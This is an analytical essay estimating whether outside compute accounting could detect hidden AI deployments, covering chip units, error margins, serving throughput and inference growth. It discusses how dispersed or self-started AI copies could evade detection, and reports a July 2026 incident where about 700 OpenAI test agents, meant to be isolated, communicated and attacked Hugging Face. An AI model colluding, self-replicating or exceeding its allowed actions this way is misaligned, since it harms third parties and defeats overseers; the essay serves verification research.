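# Detecting Unexplained AI Compute Use Against Fast-Growing Commercial Inference Demand

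## What outside accounting of AI compute tries to do

Outside accounting of AI compute tries to estimate how much computing power exists for AI, and what people use it for, without seeing operators' internal records. Analysts do it mostly to follow the AI industry, but it also bears on the safety question of whether outsiders could detect a very large AI deployment that someone kept secret. Such a deployment would need chips, buildings and a steady supply of power, all of which are hard to obtain in secret. But commercial use of AI has been growing several-fold a year, so analysts might mistake a large new block of busy chips for ordinary growth.

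### The units

A deployed AI system produces output by running a trained model, a process called inference. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are roughly word fragments, and each token takes a certain amount of arithmetic to process. Specialized chips do that arithmetic, usually by the thousand in data centers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei make up the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power.

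These chips differ a lot in speed, so accountants convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines a chip's H100e as the number of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on low-precision numbers) it can theoretically do each second, divided by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Amazon's Trainium2 chip can do 1,299 trillion, so it counts as about 0.66 H100e. Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as 2.53. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that a site of 10,000 H100e draws about 10 megawatts, or roughly a kilowatt of continuous power per H100e. By January 2026, the world's stock had passed 15 million H100e and 10 gigawatts, about twice the power New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

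H100e is a nominal rating that only loosely tracks how many tokens chips can serve. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out multi-step tasks) grew 4.6 times in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6 times. A thousand H100e of new chips can therefore serve more tokens than a thousand H100e of old ones, so counting only H100e will understate how many tokens a hidden fleet of new chips could serve.

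### The subtraction

The accounting itself is one line:

residual = observed compute − explained compute

Observed compute is whatever the accountant can count from outside: chips sold, data centers in satellite images, power drawn. Explained compute is the sum of the uses that the accountant can put a name to. If both figures were exact, the residual would equal the hidden use. Neither is exact. Write *a* for the error in the observed figure and *b* for the error in the explained figure, each positive when the estimate is too high, and the line becomes:

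residual = hidden use + *a* − *b*

The residual is a small difference between two large numbers, so a small percentage error in either can be larger than the residual itself. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 million H100e exist, legitimate users run 19.5 million of them, and somebody hides the other 0.5 million. If the accountant's count of the total is 3 percent low, at 19.4 million, and the estimate of legitimate use is 1 percent high, at about 19.7 million, the residual is minus 0.3 million even though half a million chips are hidden. If no chips are hidden, but the count is 3 percent high and the estimate of legitimate use is 1 percent low, the accountant finds about 0.8 million unexplained H100e.

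Real estimates carry larger errors than that. OpenAI's fleet should be the easiest to size, because OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its power capacity over time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI starts from the 1,900 megawatts that OpenAI gave for the end of 2025. The calculation needs the power of the computing equipment alone, so Epoch AI allows for a one-in-ten chance that the figure covers the whole facility, including cooling. It also allows for rounding. It then spreads the power over the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time, with an uncertain delay between sale and installation. The median estimate is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. If we treat the distribution as a bell curve, the relative error (the standard deviation divided by the estimate, written σ) is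 about 16 percent.

A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion and the going rental price of chips, is 1.64 million, close to the first. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 and 506,000.

The choice of which company to assign chips to can also introduce error. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on a fleet that may be up to a quarter the size of OpenAI's own. Whether those chips count as OpenAI's or Microsoft's is a matter of convention, but counting them under both overstates the explained compute and could conceal an equal number of hidden chips. Most of the compute to be explained also lies outside the best-known developers. *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*, from Epoch AI, gives a best guess of less than 4 million H100e for the combined fleets of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025.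 Much of the rest serves cloud customers and uses such as advertising systems, which outsiders can identify only by category.

Nobody can list every legitimate user, so the accountant estimates a baseline, the compute that legitimate activity is expected to use at a given date. The explained term is therefore partly a forecast of something that grows very fast. Some of the errors are also systematic, so they do not average out. For example, if the accountant misreads what companies mean by a megawatt, every fleet size estimated from power figures will be off in the same direction.

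### What could be hiding

Writers on AI treaties worry most about undeclared data centers. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) uses the term "dark compute" for facilities that states might deploy to evade restrictions. Subtracting known use from total compute is best suited to this case, because the chips appear in any total built from production or sales but not in known use. A total built from satellite images of known sites would also omit the chips, so the subtraction would not reveal them.

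Diverted chips are a different problem because they can be counted in the wrong country even when the world total and the world residual are correct. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research organization C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records to trace how Nvidia chips restricted by US export controls still reach China. The routes include purchases by universities and transshipment through Southeast Asia.

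An undisclosed deployment may not need secret hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives disinformation farms, cyberattack operations and unsafe research as examples of large uses that an inspection of public AI products would miss. An operator could run any of these on chips that it is publicly known to have. An outsider who treats chips as explained once their operator is identified would therefore count the hidden use as explained too.

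The same goes for AI copies running without authorization, whether because a thief took the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or because an AI system started the copies itself. They would look like another cloud customer on rented machines and like the developer's own use on the developer's machines. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that monitoring inference is hard because the monitor has to know about every copy, and they suggest that keeping the weights inside a few secure data centers may be the only way to do it. A better chip count would not help find copies that run on chips the accountant has already assigned to someone.

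### Alarms and checks

An unusually large residual is a warning sign. An outside accountant can find one without anyone's cooperation, but it does not establish much by itself, because an error in either term can produce it.

In a check of declared use, an operator reports what its chips did, and a checker compares the report with a count. Baker and colleagues build their whole scheme on such reports. The checker must confirm that declared uses are accurate and within the rules, and that no uses are missing, whether in known data centers or hidden ones. Baker and colleagues adapted this from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which asks separately whether a state's nuclear declaration is correct and whether it is complete. They call their approach "AI compute accounting", but it differs from the outside accounting described here because it relies on operators' declarations, which an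 outside accountant doesn't have.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one way to check an operator's declared workloads. The checker records a hash (a short digital fingerprint) and a time stamp for all data entering or leaving a data center. Later, on request, the operator has to show that its declared workloads match the recorded traffic. An undisclosed job inside a known cluster should fail that test. The method does not cover undeclared hardware. Outside accounting has roughly the reverse coverage, since it works best on chips that nobody claims and is weakest at determining what claimed chips are doing.

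### Who keeps such accounts

Epoch AI probably publishes the most detailed public accounts, with separate datasets for chips sold, chips owned (since April 2026) and chips used by the leading developers (since September 2026). Ownership and use need separate datasets because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* covers global computing capacity and data center power. Financial and industry analysts supply many of the raw figures, and competitors sometimes do too. Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's fleet relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI widens the error range for that figure because a rival may have reasons to distort it.

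Energy agencies approach the problem through electric power. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the US Energy Information Administration identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States with an estimated capacity of 10,275 megawatts. This is a fair precedent for estimating the size of a scattered computing industry from outside.

Intelligence services can also use informants, intercepted communications and hacking. Baker and colleagues list intelligence gathering as one of six possible layers of verification. They say it could work without the other side's consent, but that its effectiveness is unclear. The public literature is not enough to determine how small a facility these services could find.

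### Is large-scale compute detectable?

Some argue that AI compute is detectable because the hardware is specialized and bulky. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief that gives the board's independent view and not the UN's, lists detectability among five reasons to build verification on compute. Large-scale AI development needs a lot of physical equipment, often in large clusters, which makes compute easier to monitor than data or algorithms. The board adds that one company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

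Baker and colleagues reach a similar view by comparing six resources on how specific each is to large-scale AI and how much physical space it takes up. Algorithms are specialized but take up almost no space. Electricity generation takes up a lot of space, but electricity has many other uses. High-end chips do fairly well on both properties, so an inspector can account for them without examining much unrelated activity.

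Both arguments show only that chips are easier to watch than the alternatives, and neither source claims that hiding a large number of them is impossible. The advisory board warns of smuggled chips and of developers who rent capacity in another jurisdiction. Baker and colleagues say that data centers might be hidden or dispersed.

In an appendix, Scher and Thiergart advise governments to track chips in preference to data centers, because a state that already had the chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000. Such a cluster needs about 6 megawatts, similar to 5,500 American homes, and the world has around 500 data centers above 10 megawatts. Twenty such clusters could work together on one large training run, and an added cost of, say, 30 percent would not deter a government. Inspecting every data center would also waste effort, since most data center power goes to things other than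 AI. The chip supply chain, by contrast, runs through fewer than 20 fabrication plants. Scher and Thiergart still recommend monitoring both chips and data centers.

Both camps want to track chips, but they disagree about whether anyone would find a building full of chips that had dropped out of the record. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how the chance of detection varies with a site's size. A site with 10,000 H100e has cooling equipment that is unusual for such a small building. A satellite image classifier found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. At 1,000 H100e, the cooling looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and at 100, everything fits in a 12-meter container. They conclude that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100e if nobody is trying to hide them, but that they cannot rule out hidden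 sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e under active concealment. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single open-source analysis. The range under concealment is closer to informed judgment than to measurement.

Most of this literature focuses on training, and a hidden deployment looks easier to scatter. Chips in a training run must exchange huge amounts of data, while separate copies of a model answering separate requests don't need to exchange any. Scher and Thiergart rely on this difference when they propose limiting the connections between groups of, for example, 128 chips, so that the groups can still serve text but can no longer train together efficiently. A group that size is not much bigger than the contents of the 12-meter container.

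Splitting compute across many small sites makes it much harder to find by looking for buildings but hardly affects a chip count, since a hundred sites of 5,000 chips add up to the same total as one site of 500,000. Chip counts are also incomplete, though. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to an owner. They guess that further work would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. For comparison, Epoch AI's median estimate of all the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025 is 1.19 million H100e.

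### Compute as a limit on what goes unnoticed

People who expect scarce compute to keep a secret or runaway AI operation small often reason that doing a great deal of work takes many copies of a model, many copies take many chips, and somebody would notice that many chips. The last step holds only if the operation's footprint, meaning the chips, power and money it uses, is larger than the errors made in subtracting explained compute use from the total. Scarce compute may still limit the size of a smaller operation, but the accounting will not reveal it.

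The practical meaning of a detection limit also changes over time, even if the accountant's precision stays the same. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training algorithms become about three times more efficient each year, so a model that took 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. Baker and colleagues, who limit their own scheme to the use of thousands of chips over several months, doubt that a frontier model has to run at scale to be dangerous. To interpret a detection limit in chips, one therefore has to know how many copies of a model those chips could run and how much work the copies could do.

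## How large a hidden deployment would be

The number of copies of a model that a set of chips can run depends on how many tokens a second each chip can produce and how many each copy writes. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens a second the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could serve if they all ran the same AI model. At the end of 2025, those chips were about 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million of the newer GB300s.

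The calculation uses Kimi K2.6, an open-weight AI model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The model has a trillion weights and uses about 32 billion of them to process each token. Epoch AI chose it because it was the most capable open model on Epoch's own index, roughly level with GPT-5.

### What limits a chip

A language model handles a request in two stages. It first reads all the input tokens in parallel and stores intermediate results in memory, in what engineers call the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to reread the input later. Then it writes the output one token at a time. In both stages the chips have to do arithmetic and also move data between memory and processor. These can overlap, so Epoch AI takes the time for a stage to be whichever is longer:

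stage time = max(arithmetic time, data-moving time)

Take a rack of 72 GB200s handling *B* requests at once, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Reading the input takes about *B* milliseconds of arithmetic and almost no data movement, because the rack loads the 500 gigabytes of weights only once. Writing is limited by data movement. For every new token, the rack has to load the weights again, plus the cache of every request. Its memory can move 576 terabytes a second, so writing 1,000 tokens takes about 868 + 0.5*B* milliseconds of data movement and 0.5*B* of arithmetic. (Epoch AI gives 0.3*B* for the arithmetic in one place and 0.5*B* in another. The difference changes the final rate by about 15 percent.)

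While the rack is busy moving data for one batch, it can use the idle arithmetic capacity to start reading the next. A full cycle then takes the longer of these two times:

- arithmetic: 1.5*B* milliseconds
- data movement: 869 + 0.5*B* milliseconds

The time to load the weights equals the time to do the arithmetic at about 869 requests. Below that number, extra requests add little time because they share a single load of the weights. Above it, the rack's arithmetic capacity is fully used, and it produces 1,000 tokens every 1.5 milliseconds, or about 670,000 a second, however many requests it handles.

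Real racks fall well short of this. Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit 111 measured runs from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX*, a public dashboard of inference tests. In the best fit, chips reached 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their rated memory bandwidth, with a 5-millisecond delay per step. After this correction, a GB200 rack serves about 400,000 output tokens a second.

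I would treat that figure as an extrapolation. Before the correction, the model overestimated the measured runs by a factor of five on average, though by less at high throughput. The largest runs also used systems much smaller than a full rack.

Worldwide, about 27,000 GB200 racks at 400,000 tokens a second each give 10.8 billion tokens a second. The 21,000 GB300 racks, which have 1.5 times the arithmetic speed, add 12.6 billion. The total is about 23 billion, close to Epoch AI's rounded 20 billion.

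Longer inputs reduce this sharply. Epoch AI's estimate drops to 6 billion output tokens a second with 25,000 tokens of input per request, and to 500 million with 128,000. An input 16 times as long cuts output by a factor of 40. The main reason is that the computation needed for attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the earlier ones, grows with the square of the input length.

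### From tokens to copies

In this section, a copy is one instance of the model that writes 35 tokens a second without a break and reads a fresh input for every 1,000 tokens it writes. Epoch AI uses 35 tokens a second as the slowest speed that feels acceptable to a user. A copy therefore writes about 3 million tokens a day. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Meta's employees were each using about 1 million output tokens a day.

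For 8,000-token inputs, the division goes like this:

20 billion tokens a second ÷ 3.4 million GPUs ≈ 5,900 per GPU

5,900 ÷ 35 ≈ 168 copies per GPU

The same calculation gives about 50 copies per GPU for 25,000-token inputs and about 4 for 128,000-token inputs. So 100,000 copies would need roughly 600 GPUs in the previous case, 2,000 with 25,000-token inputs, and 24,000 with 128,000-token inputs.

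A GB200 rack has enough memory to hold 168 short-input copies per GPU. *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) analyzes serving in terms of four limits: arithmetic, memory bandwidth, memory capacity, and the delays when chips synchronize. The steps above use arithmetic and bandwidth, and the calibration roughly absorbs synchronization, so only capacity still needs a check. Each short-input copy needs about 0.3 gigabytes of cache. A rack with 12,000 copies would need about 3.5 terabytes for the caches and half a terabyte for the weights, and a GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes.

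### Chips, megawatts and money

A GB200 counts as 2.53 H100e, and I assume the same for the GB300 because its advantage is in 4-bit arithmetic and memory. The table uses 2 kilowatts per chip, about a fifth less than the rule of one kilowatt per H100e would give. SemiAnalysis' published throughput per chip and per megawatt imply about 1.9 kilowatts for each B300, a close relative of the GB300. SemiAnalysis' *AMD Instinct MI355X* gives 2.09 kilowatts, including cooling and supporting equipment, for an AMD chip with similar 8-bit speed.

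The same dashboard implies that a B300 costs about $2.26 an hour to own and run, or roughly $20,000 a year. An operator renting at market prices would probably pay more.

The last column divides by the January 2026 world total of 15 million H100e.

| Copies | Input per request (tokens) | Blackwell GPUs | H100e | Power | Cost per year | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 8,000 | 600 | 1,500 | 1.2 MW | $12 million | 0.01% |
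| 100,000 | 25,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 4 MW | $40 million | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | 128,000 | 24,000 | 60,000 | 48 MW | $480 million | 0.4% |
| 1 million | 8,000 | 6,000 | 15,000 | 12 MW | $120 million | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 25,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 40 MW | $400 million | 0.3% |
| 1 million | 128,000 | 240,000 | 600,000 | 480 MW | $4.8 billion | 4% |
| 10 million | 8,000 | 60,000 | 150,000 | 120 MW | $1.2 billion | 1% |
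| 10 million | 25,000 | 200,000 | 500,000 | 400 MW | $4 billion | 3% |
| 10 million | 128,000 | 2.4 million | 6 million | 4,800 MW | $48 billion | 40% |

These shares are probably too high. Epoch AI says its figure of 3.4 million Blackwell GPUs covered roughly 40 percent of world supply. That implies a total of about 21 million H100e, which would cut every share by nearly a third. The world's stock has also grown since then, so the same deployment is a smaller share each quarter.

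Epoch AI puts the data center Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at roughly 700,000 H100e, 1.1 gigawatts and $35 billion in capital costs. A million copies with long inputs would need most of a site like that. A hundred thousand copies with short inputs would need 1.2 megawatts, which is within the size range of buildings that the satellite classifier described earlier missed.

One H100e of Blackwell capacity supports about 66 copies with short inputs, 20 with medium inputs, or 1.7 with long ones. A site of 10,000 H100e, Koopmanschap and Barten's rough limit for finding unconcealed sites, could therefore run about 660,000, 200,000 or 17,000 copies, respectively. A detection limit that sounds tight in chips can still allow many copies, and the number depends mainly on how much text each copy reads.

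### What changes the numbers

The long-input rows assume more compute per copy than most agents need. Epoch AI treats each request as a single turn, so a copy with a 128,000-token context reads all of it again for each request. An agent mostly keeps its earlier context in the cache, and SemiAnalysis notes that the cached share of the input approaches 100 percent as a session goes on. Inc. Russia reports figures from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that cached prompts make up over 85 percent of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. The figures cover only one platform, in which the firm is an investor, but a high cached share is what one would expect from how agents work.

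With caching, an agent that reuses nearly all of its context needs a third or less of the chips shown in the long-input rows. A 128,000-token context takes up about 4.5 gigabytes of cache, and the rack has to read all of it for each token written. At 35 tokens a second, each copy of the model reads about 157 gigabytes a second. At 30 percent of its rated memory bandwidth, a GB200 rack can move about 170 terabytes a second, of which reloading the weights takes about 17. The rest is enough for about 1,000 copies, or 14 per GPU, compared with 4 when the model rereads the whole context instead of caching it. Some servers also use a small draft model to guess several tokens ahead, which the main model then checks in one pass, and this would raise the number of copies further.

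Larger models, however, need more chips. Kimi K2.6 sells for $4.00 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sells for 7.5 times as much. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI makes a gross margin of about 50 percent and that Moonshot sells close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much to serve, and if cost is roughly proportional to chips, a copy of it needs nearly four times as many. For a frontier model running agents with long, mostly cached contexts, this increase and the caching correction roughly cancel. Both estimates are rough and they cancel by coincidence, but the long-input rows are therefore a tolerable guess for that case.

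Many agents need less context than that. NVIDIA describes AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions with inputs from 5,000 to 131,000 tokens and a mean of about 27,000. Epoch AI treats 25,000 tokens as typical for coding agents. I'd use the medium-input rows as the default for a model of Kimi's size and multiply by four for a frontier model.

Halving each copy's speed from 35 to about 17 tokens a second halves the chips needed per copy but also halves its output, so the chips needed per token stay the same. A hidden deployment could run slowly because it has no customers waiting for answers. Running copies faster than 35 tokens a second takes disproportionately more chips once the rack can no longer fill large batches. On SemiAnalysis' dashboard, a B300's throughput falls from 2,181 to 1,173 tokens a second as simultaneous requests drop from about 24 to 7 so that each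 can run faster.

The size of a hidden deployment also depends on the type of chip. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. The index assumes an agent with 262,000 tokens of cached context and about 1,000 new tokens per request, according to the Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). On this index, a GB300 does the work of eight H200s (the H100's successor), although its H100e rating is only about 2.5 times that of an H200. A deployment on H200s would therefore need about three times the H100e in the table, and more than five times the power. Nvidia's next platform, the VR200, scores about 2.2 times as high as the GB300, so a deployment on the newest chips would be smaller than the table suggests. However, the index measures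 potential throughput, and when Epoch AI tested it on the larger Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved only about half the modelled figure.

Epoch AI's factor of eight per chip works out to a bit under six per megawatt. NVIDIA claims a bigger gap, up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt for a GB300 rack as for H200s, but that is a vendor's best case, on one model at one required speed.

The number of model copies an operator can run also depends on how the chips are connected. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison*, a GB300 in a 72-chip rack processes 19,064 tokens a second, against 4,015 for a B200, another Blackwell chip. NVIDIA credits its own result partly to the fast links between all 72 chips in a rack. If those links explain much of the difference, an operator who scattered chips in small groups could still run separate copies of a large model, but far fewer per chip. That would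 make scattering less attractive than the argument about separate copies implies, at least for models with trillions of weights.

Two other estimates provide a cross-check. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, to estimate that the hardware made over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's best models, or billions on cheaper ones. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the upper bound at nearly 2 billion. Using the per-GPU figures above, the 3.4 million Blackwell GPUs of 2025 could run between 14 million and 570 million copies, which is in the same broad range for a smaller fleet. All three estimates come from Epoch AI, so their agreement is more a sign of consistency than independent confirmation.

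### The agents in the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased internal one.

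OpenAI withheld some quantitative detail and METR gives no figure for compute, so any estimate rests on assumptions. If all 1,200 agents ran at once, each writing 35 tokens a second nonstop and rereading a 128,000-token context for every 1,000 tokens written, they would need about 290 GPUs at 4.2 copies per GPU. If their models took four times as many chips as Kimi K2.6, they would need about 1,100 GPUs, or 2,900 H100e and 2.3 megawatts. With medium inputs and a model of Kimi's size, they would need about 24 GPUs.

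I'd guess the true figure was in the tens or hundreds of GPUs. The high estimate is generous because agents joined over several days and activity peaked on July 11. Even at that estimate, five days on 1,100 GPUs would cost about $300,000 at the hourly rate above. METR spent roughly $400,000 in API credits investigating the incident, although API prices include the seller's margin.

The high estimate for the agents is less than 0.2 percent of OpenAI's whole fleet, using Epoch AI's median estimate of 1.74 million H100e for the end of 2025. The fleet had probably grown by July, since Epoch AI expected the top developers' compute to keep growing faster than the world's in 2026. The 16 percent relative error in the fleet estimate is around 280,000 H100e, roughly a hundred times the agents' compute.

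A perfect count of OpenAI's chips wouldn't have helped detect these 1,200 agents either, because they were among tens of thousands that OpenAI itself had launched for the evaluation.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, and responders traced it to agents. On-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when, after an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked.

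Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that before METR's review, people believed one or two agents were involved. METR's investigators arrived at roughly 700 after working at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, using more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did.

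## How fast legitimate AI serving has grown

An outside accountant has to detect compute use like this against a baseline that keeps growing. A million copies with 25,000-token inputs would need about 50,000 H100e. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI's fleet grew from 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later, or about 50,000 more every two weeks. A baseline two weeks out of date would therefore be off by about as much compute as the million copies need.

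Several public data series track the growth of legitimate AI serving in tokens, power, chips or revenue. Over a year, the slowest has about doubled and the fastest has grown almost fiftyfold.

### Google's token counts

Pichai (2026), Google's chief executive, said in his speech *I/O 2026* that Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month across its products in May 2024, about 480 trillion in May 2025 and over 3.2 quadrillion (3,200 trillion) in May 2026. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* gives monthly totals of 980 trillion for June 2025 and 1.3 quadrillion for October 2025.

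The count grew 49-fold in one year and 6.7-fold in the next. Growth in the second year was uneven. The count doubled between May and June 2025, grew by another third over the next four months, and then grew 2.5-fold in the seven months to May 2026.

Google also publishes a narrower figure, the number of tokens that pass through its API, which outside developers use to call a model from their own software. The *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) of Alphabet, Google's parent company, put this at seven billion tokens a minute. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) lists just over 10 billion, 16 billion, 22 billion and nearly 32 billion for the next four quarters. That is 4.6-fold growth in a year, with growth of between 1.4-fold and 1.6-fold each quarter.

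At 32 billion tokens a minute, the API handles about 1.4 quadrillion a month, slightly more than all of Google's products together handled in October 2025. In May 2026, the API accounted for about a quarter of Google's total. The rest presumably came mostly from Google's own products, such as search and the Gemini app.

A small part may come from Google's own staff. Pichai said Google's internal AI developer tools processed half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and more than three trillion a day by May. The May figure is less than 3 percent of Google's total.

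He also said that top companies were each processing about a trillion tokens a day. If a copy writes about 3 million tokens a day and reads 8 to 25 tokens for each one it writes, as in the previous section, that is as many tokens as 13,000 to 37,000 copies would process running nonstop. A secret deployment of that size on rented chips would look like another large customer.

### Power, chips and revenue

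OpenAI's data center capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Capacity roughly tripled each year, and computing power grew faster, about fourfold a year, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.

These figures cover research and training as well as serving. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, and that research took a larger share in 2024. OpenAI's serving compute must therefore have grown faster than its total compute, though nobody outside the company knows exactly how much faster.

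Worldwide figures are smoother because they combine many buyers. By Epoch AI's count, total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but only 2.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so total capacity should settle into growing at close to that rate as long as sales keep their pace. A single supplier's shipments can still jump. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e.

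Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold (90 percent interval 4.2 to 5.1) in the year to mid-2026, nearly twice the growth of 8-bit compute. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied about 73 percent of this capacity by mid-2026 but only half of the rated arithmetic performance.

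Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow more slowly from here. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as chips sold a year earlier. If a whole year's additions grew at that rate, a stock that had gained 3.6 in one year, going from 1 to 4.6, would gain about 11.9 in the next and reach 16.5. That is 3.6-fold growth, down from 4.6-fold. Nvidia's next platform also offers a smaller improvement per chip than Blackwell did.

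Revenue can grow at a different rate from usage. Fast-growing companies usually quote a run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's run rate grew tenfold in 2025, to $9 billion, according to Epoch AI. Google Cloud's revenue grew 103 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026) reports from Alphabet's results, while Google's API tokens more than quadrupled.

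| Series | Period | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Google, all tokens | May 2024 to May 2025 | 49-fold |
| Google, all tokens | May 2025 to May 2026 | 6.7-fold |
| Google, API tokens | Q3 2025 to Q3 2026 | 4.6-fold |
| Google Cloud, revenue | Q3 2025 to Q3 2026 | 2.0-fold |
| Anthropic, revenue run rate | 2025 | 10-fold |
| OpenAI, power | 2025 | 3.2-fold |
| OpenAI, H100e | 2025 | 4.5-fold |
| World, H100e | Q2 2025 to Q2 2026 | 2.6-fold |
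| World, agentic inference capacity | Q2 2025 to Q2 2026 | 4.6-fold |

### Why the series disagree

Some of the token growth comes from models generating more tokens per request. Reasoning models work through a problem in intermediate text before they answer, and that text also counts. The Decoder attributes the 2025 growth mainly to Google's switch to such models, citing an analysis in which Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens per request as its predecessor. Such a switch raises the token count without any new users, but that growth ends once every request uses the new model.

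Increased use probably explains more of the growth in the later figures. According to Pichai, the Gemini app's monthly users went from 400 million to over 900 million in the year to May 2026, and its daily requests grew more than sevenfold, which implies about three times as many requests per user. Requests to the app grew about as fast as Google's total tokens, although that total also covers other products.

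Google also generates tokens for people who never asked for an AI model. Its search results include AI Overviews, short AI-written answers that reach more than 2.5 billion people a month. A company can expand a feature like this very quickly because it already has the users and can decide on its own to show it to them.

Agents raise token counts more than they raise the work that chips do. Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code and takes 50 steps, writing 1,000 tokens in each. The total is about 2.3 million tokens if the operator counts the model's full context at every step, but 70,000 if it counts each token only once. The actual work lies in between, because most of the input is cached. Pichai describes tokens as the units of data that Google's models process, but doesn't explain how Google counts cached ones.

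SemiAnalysis reports that agents now dominate production inference traffic. Programming's share of AI queries rose from 11 to about 50 percent in a year, according to OpenRouter, as cited in an IT-Online article that promotes Nvidia's hardware.

The same ambiguity makes it hard to estimate how many chips a given number of tokens requires. Google's 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month come to about 1.2 billion a second. In Epoch AI's model from the previous section, the world's 3.4 million Blackwell GPUs generate 20 billion output tokens a second while processing eight times as many input tokens. If Google's tokens had the same mix of input and output, serving them would take less than 1 percent of those GPUs, or about 60,000 H100e. If they were all output, it would take 530,000 H100e.

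The low figure is surely too low, because Google has to keep spare capacity for busy hours and its tokens may include images and video. But a single unknown makes the two figures differ ninefold, and that gap is larger than many of the deployments an accountant would want to find.

Falling serving costs also let tokens grow faster than chips. In the year to mid-2026, the capacity for agentic inference per H100e grew about 1.8-fold (4.6 divided by 2.6), while Google's tokens grew 6.7-fold over nearly the same year. If Google's chips improved as much as the world's, it would have needed about 3.8 times as many H100e to serve those tokens, but the world's stock grew only 2.6-fold. Google could have closed that gap with better software, smaller models, a larger share of the world's chips or chips taken from other work. Software and smaller models can account for a lot. Epoch AI estimates that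 the cost of inference at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, said that Google had just cut the cost of a response in AI Mode, its conversational search, to the lowest since launch.

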